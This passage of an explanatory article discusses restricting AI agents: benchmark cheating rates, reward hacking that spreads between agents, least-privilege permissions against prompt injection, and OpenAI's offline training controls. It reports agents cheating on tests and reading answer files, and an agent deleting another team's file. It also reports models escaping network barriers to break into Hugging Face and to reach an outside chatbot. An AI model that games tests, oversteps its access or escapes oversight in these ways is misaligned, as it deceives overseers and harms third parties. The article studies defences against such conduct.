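On the tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Performance on the original tasks fell slightly, perhaps because agents sometimes asked for help with tasks they could have solved.

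GPT-5 apparently preferred asking for help to cheating, and cheating to failing. If so, the monotonicity argument applies to the agent, and the new option benefits the developer too. Part of the improvement may come from the instructions that went with the option, since they reminded the agent to look for errors.

The option works only if somebody answers the agent's requests for help. It also lets outsiders interfere. Someone who knows that an agent stops at any faulty test can halt it by planting one, just as pedestrians can stop a car that always brakes for them by stepping into the road.

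### How often do current agents cheat?

The models in ImpossibleBench date from 2025, and some newer ones cheat much less. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which agents cheated to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In early December 2026, the rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

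*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) lists more of the results, including 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, also scored 4.1%, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8%. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was using.

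These rates depend heavily on the test. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates from the institute's cybersecurity tests, such as 12.6% for GPT-5.6-Sol and 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus. In these tests, models look for hidden text on a computer system, which may offer more shortcuts than ordinary work.

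What an agent can see also affects whether it cheats. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents that could see one another's work. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was any work to see. Among agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. When the record showed that an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated.

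A developer could therefore reduce cheating by removing rejected work from the shared record. Removing the whole record would reduce cheating further, but the agents would also lose their teammates' good ideas.

### Least privilege

Least privilege is the security rule that a program gets only the permissions its task needs. For a program that does one job, a developer can list these once. An LLM agent's job changes with every request, so its permissions have to change too. Suppose a user asks an agent to add up this week's invoices and email the total to Maria. Least privilege could work like this:

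1. Before the agent opens any invoice, separate software works out what the request needs.
2. It gives the agent permission to read the invoice folder and to send one email to Maria.
3. It checks each call against those permissions and refuses everything else.
4. It withdraws the permissions when the task ends.

The order matters because of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an agent will read. An invoice might contain an instruction to email the company's bank details to a stranger. If the software has already fixed the agent's permissions, the email can't go out even if the agent obeys. But the attacker can influence which permissions the agent requests if it makes the request after reading the invoice.

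Developers can't rely on models to ignore such instructions. Gray Swan also tests prompt injection, and Faisal reports that attackers who had 15 attempts against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL succeeded 94.3% of the time. Google's newest models were among the most resistant, although they cheated more than OpenAI's and Anthropic's. A low cheating rate therefore doesn't mean an agent is safe from attackers.

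To judge a restriction, a developer needs to know how many attacks it stops and how many legitimate tasks it prevents. In a hypothetical example, an email agent handles 1,000 requests, each worth 2 dollars if it succeeds. Twenty of them involve a document with hidden instructions to send data to a stranger. The agent follows these instructions 10% of the time, and each leak costs 500 dollars.

| The agent can email | Requests completed | Expected leaks | Net value |
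|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | 1,000 | 2 | $1,000 |
| Existing contacts only | 970 | 0 | $1,940 |
| Nobody | 700 | 0 | $1,400 |

Limiting the agent to existing contacts gives up 60 dollars' worth of work to prevent 1,000 dollars' worth of leaks. Banning email altogether gives up another 540 dollars' worth of work and prevents no further leaks. A developer who compared only full access and a total ban would choose the ban and miss the better restriction.

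The best choice also depends on how often the model obeys hidden instructions. If it did so only 0.1% of the time, leaks would cost 10 dollars on average, and it would be better to let the agent email anyone. Limiting the agent to existing contacts is worthwhile only if the rate is above 0.6%. But attackers adapt, so a developer shouldn't assume that a rate measured last month will hold.

### Harm through the tools that remain

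Narrow permissions don't prevent an agent from misusing the actions they allow. An agent that can email only Maria can still send her the wrong total. Sometimes neither the agent nor the user can tell that an action is harmful. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes a case in which a user asks an agent to share everything in an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One of the files, "Team Reference Sheet", contains pay information that only HR and managers may see. The agent shares it because neither the file's name nor the tool's output indicates this restriction.

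Wu and Gong wrote 60 risky requests of this kind and 60 similar but harmless ones. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, each violated the policy in 54 to 59 of the risky cases and mishandled 2 to 8 of the harmless ones. The researchers deliberately withheld the facts needed to follow the policy, so these results aren't evidence that the models were careless or disobedient, and better models would face the same difficulty.

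The remedy is to record the missing facts where a program can check them. Wu and Gong's system, Sentinel, has a record of who may see each document. Before the agent shares a file, Sentinel works out what would happen, then allows the action, blocks it or asks for clarification. It judged 93.0% of cases correctly, compared with 68.8% for a filter that checked only the content.

Sentinel had a complete and accurate record to work from, which few companies have. Still, removing the sharing tool would also have prevented all the harmless sharing, while Sentinel removes the action only when it would break a rule.

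### Training without the live internet

OpenAI applies the largest restriction of this kind to models that nobody outside the company can use yet. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains how it limits its most capable models from training to release. During training, the models have no access to the live internet. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Japanese news account of the document, describes three barriers: a restricted environment for each task, a virtual machine that separates the task from the underlying computer, and a network boundary around the whole cluster.

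OpenAI tightened these controls after an incident in July, when its models got past the controls meant to keep them offline during a cybersecurity test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, during a training task that involved searching, an agent found a gap in the network's address system and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, but staff took about another two and a half hours to stop the task. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added two more barriers.

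Monitoring alone could therefore leave an agent online for hours. OpenAI has since built a system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, but a person or program still has to give that order, while a working barrier blocks the agent without one. The September incident also shows that removing an action is harder than deleting a tool from a list, since the agent reached the internet through a service that was there for another purpose.

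OpenAI gives three reasons for limiting models more strictly during training than after release. The models have not finished their safety training, researchers sometimes run them on a much larger scale than customers do, and they take huge numbers of actions that no person reviews individually. In one research project, OpenAI used 10,000 agents together on a mathematical problem.

OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Many research jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models did. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, describes the offline environments the company has built for training its models. The company has not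 published a figure for how much ability, if any, its models lose by training offline.

The restriction also ends before the models reach the public. Once OpenAI's staff start using a model for work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk and tests the model's behaviour before allowing it. Game-playing agents trained with a mask often did badly once it was removed, which is one reason for caution. But because the mask blocked only impossible actions, that result doesn't show whether a model trained offline is more likely to misuse the internet later.

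### What restrictions cost

Some restrictions fail because users switch them off. Suppose an agent asks its user to approve 200 actions a day, one of which is harmful. At 15 seconds each, reading the requests takes 50 minutes. If the user gets tired of this and approves everything in advance, they lose the chance to catch the harmful action. The agent then has more freedom than it would under a looser rule that the user was willing to keep.

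If the software automatically allows 190 routine actions, such as reading files in the current project, the user has only ten requests to read. OpenAI takes a similar approach with staff who use its coding agent, Codex. By default, they must use Auto-Review, which assesses the agent's actions and refers risky ones to the user.

Other restrictions do little or nothing to hinder honest work because it doesn't require the forbidden action. An agent repairing a program has no reason to edit the tests used to grade the repair, so read-only access to them barely limits its work. The same restriction would make the job impossible for an agent asked to write new tests. Removing all access to the tests makes even repairs harder, since tests help an agent check whether its work is correct.

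Limiting the number of attempts falls in between. When Zhong and colleagues let agents submit work several times and see which tests had failed, the average pass rate on the original tasks rose from 80% to 83%, but cheating on tasks with contradictory tests rose from 33% to 38%. If 5% of a developer's tasks have contradictory tests, extra attempts would produce about 2.85 more passes and 0.25 more cheats per 100 tasks. Limiting attempts would be worthwhile only if a cheat did more than 11 times as much harm as a pass did good.

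A restriction can improve an agent's work if it blocks a shortcut the agent would have taken instead of solving a problem it could solve. A restriction that only removes false successes can make performance look worse. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes a test of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The models passed in 41.5% of attempts, but in only 26.1% without cheating. In many of the other passing attempts, they had found published solutions online or read the answers from the testing system's files.

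A restriction that stopped all the cheating could therefore lower the pass rate by 15.4 points without losing any honest solutions. The number of honest solutions might even rise if some of the models that looked up an answer could have worked it out themselves.

The researchers told the agents not to cheat instead of cutting off their internet access. With the strictest warning, the share of attempts that involved cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more than before. The remaining cheating also shifted from searching the web towards probing the testing system. Cutting off internet access would have stopped the searches entirely, but the evaluator would also have had to secure the testing system. To find out how much such a restriction hurts performance, the evaluator should check passes for cheating with and without it, and compare only those achieved without cheating.
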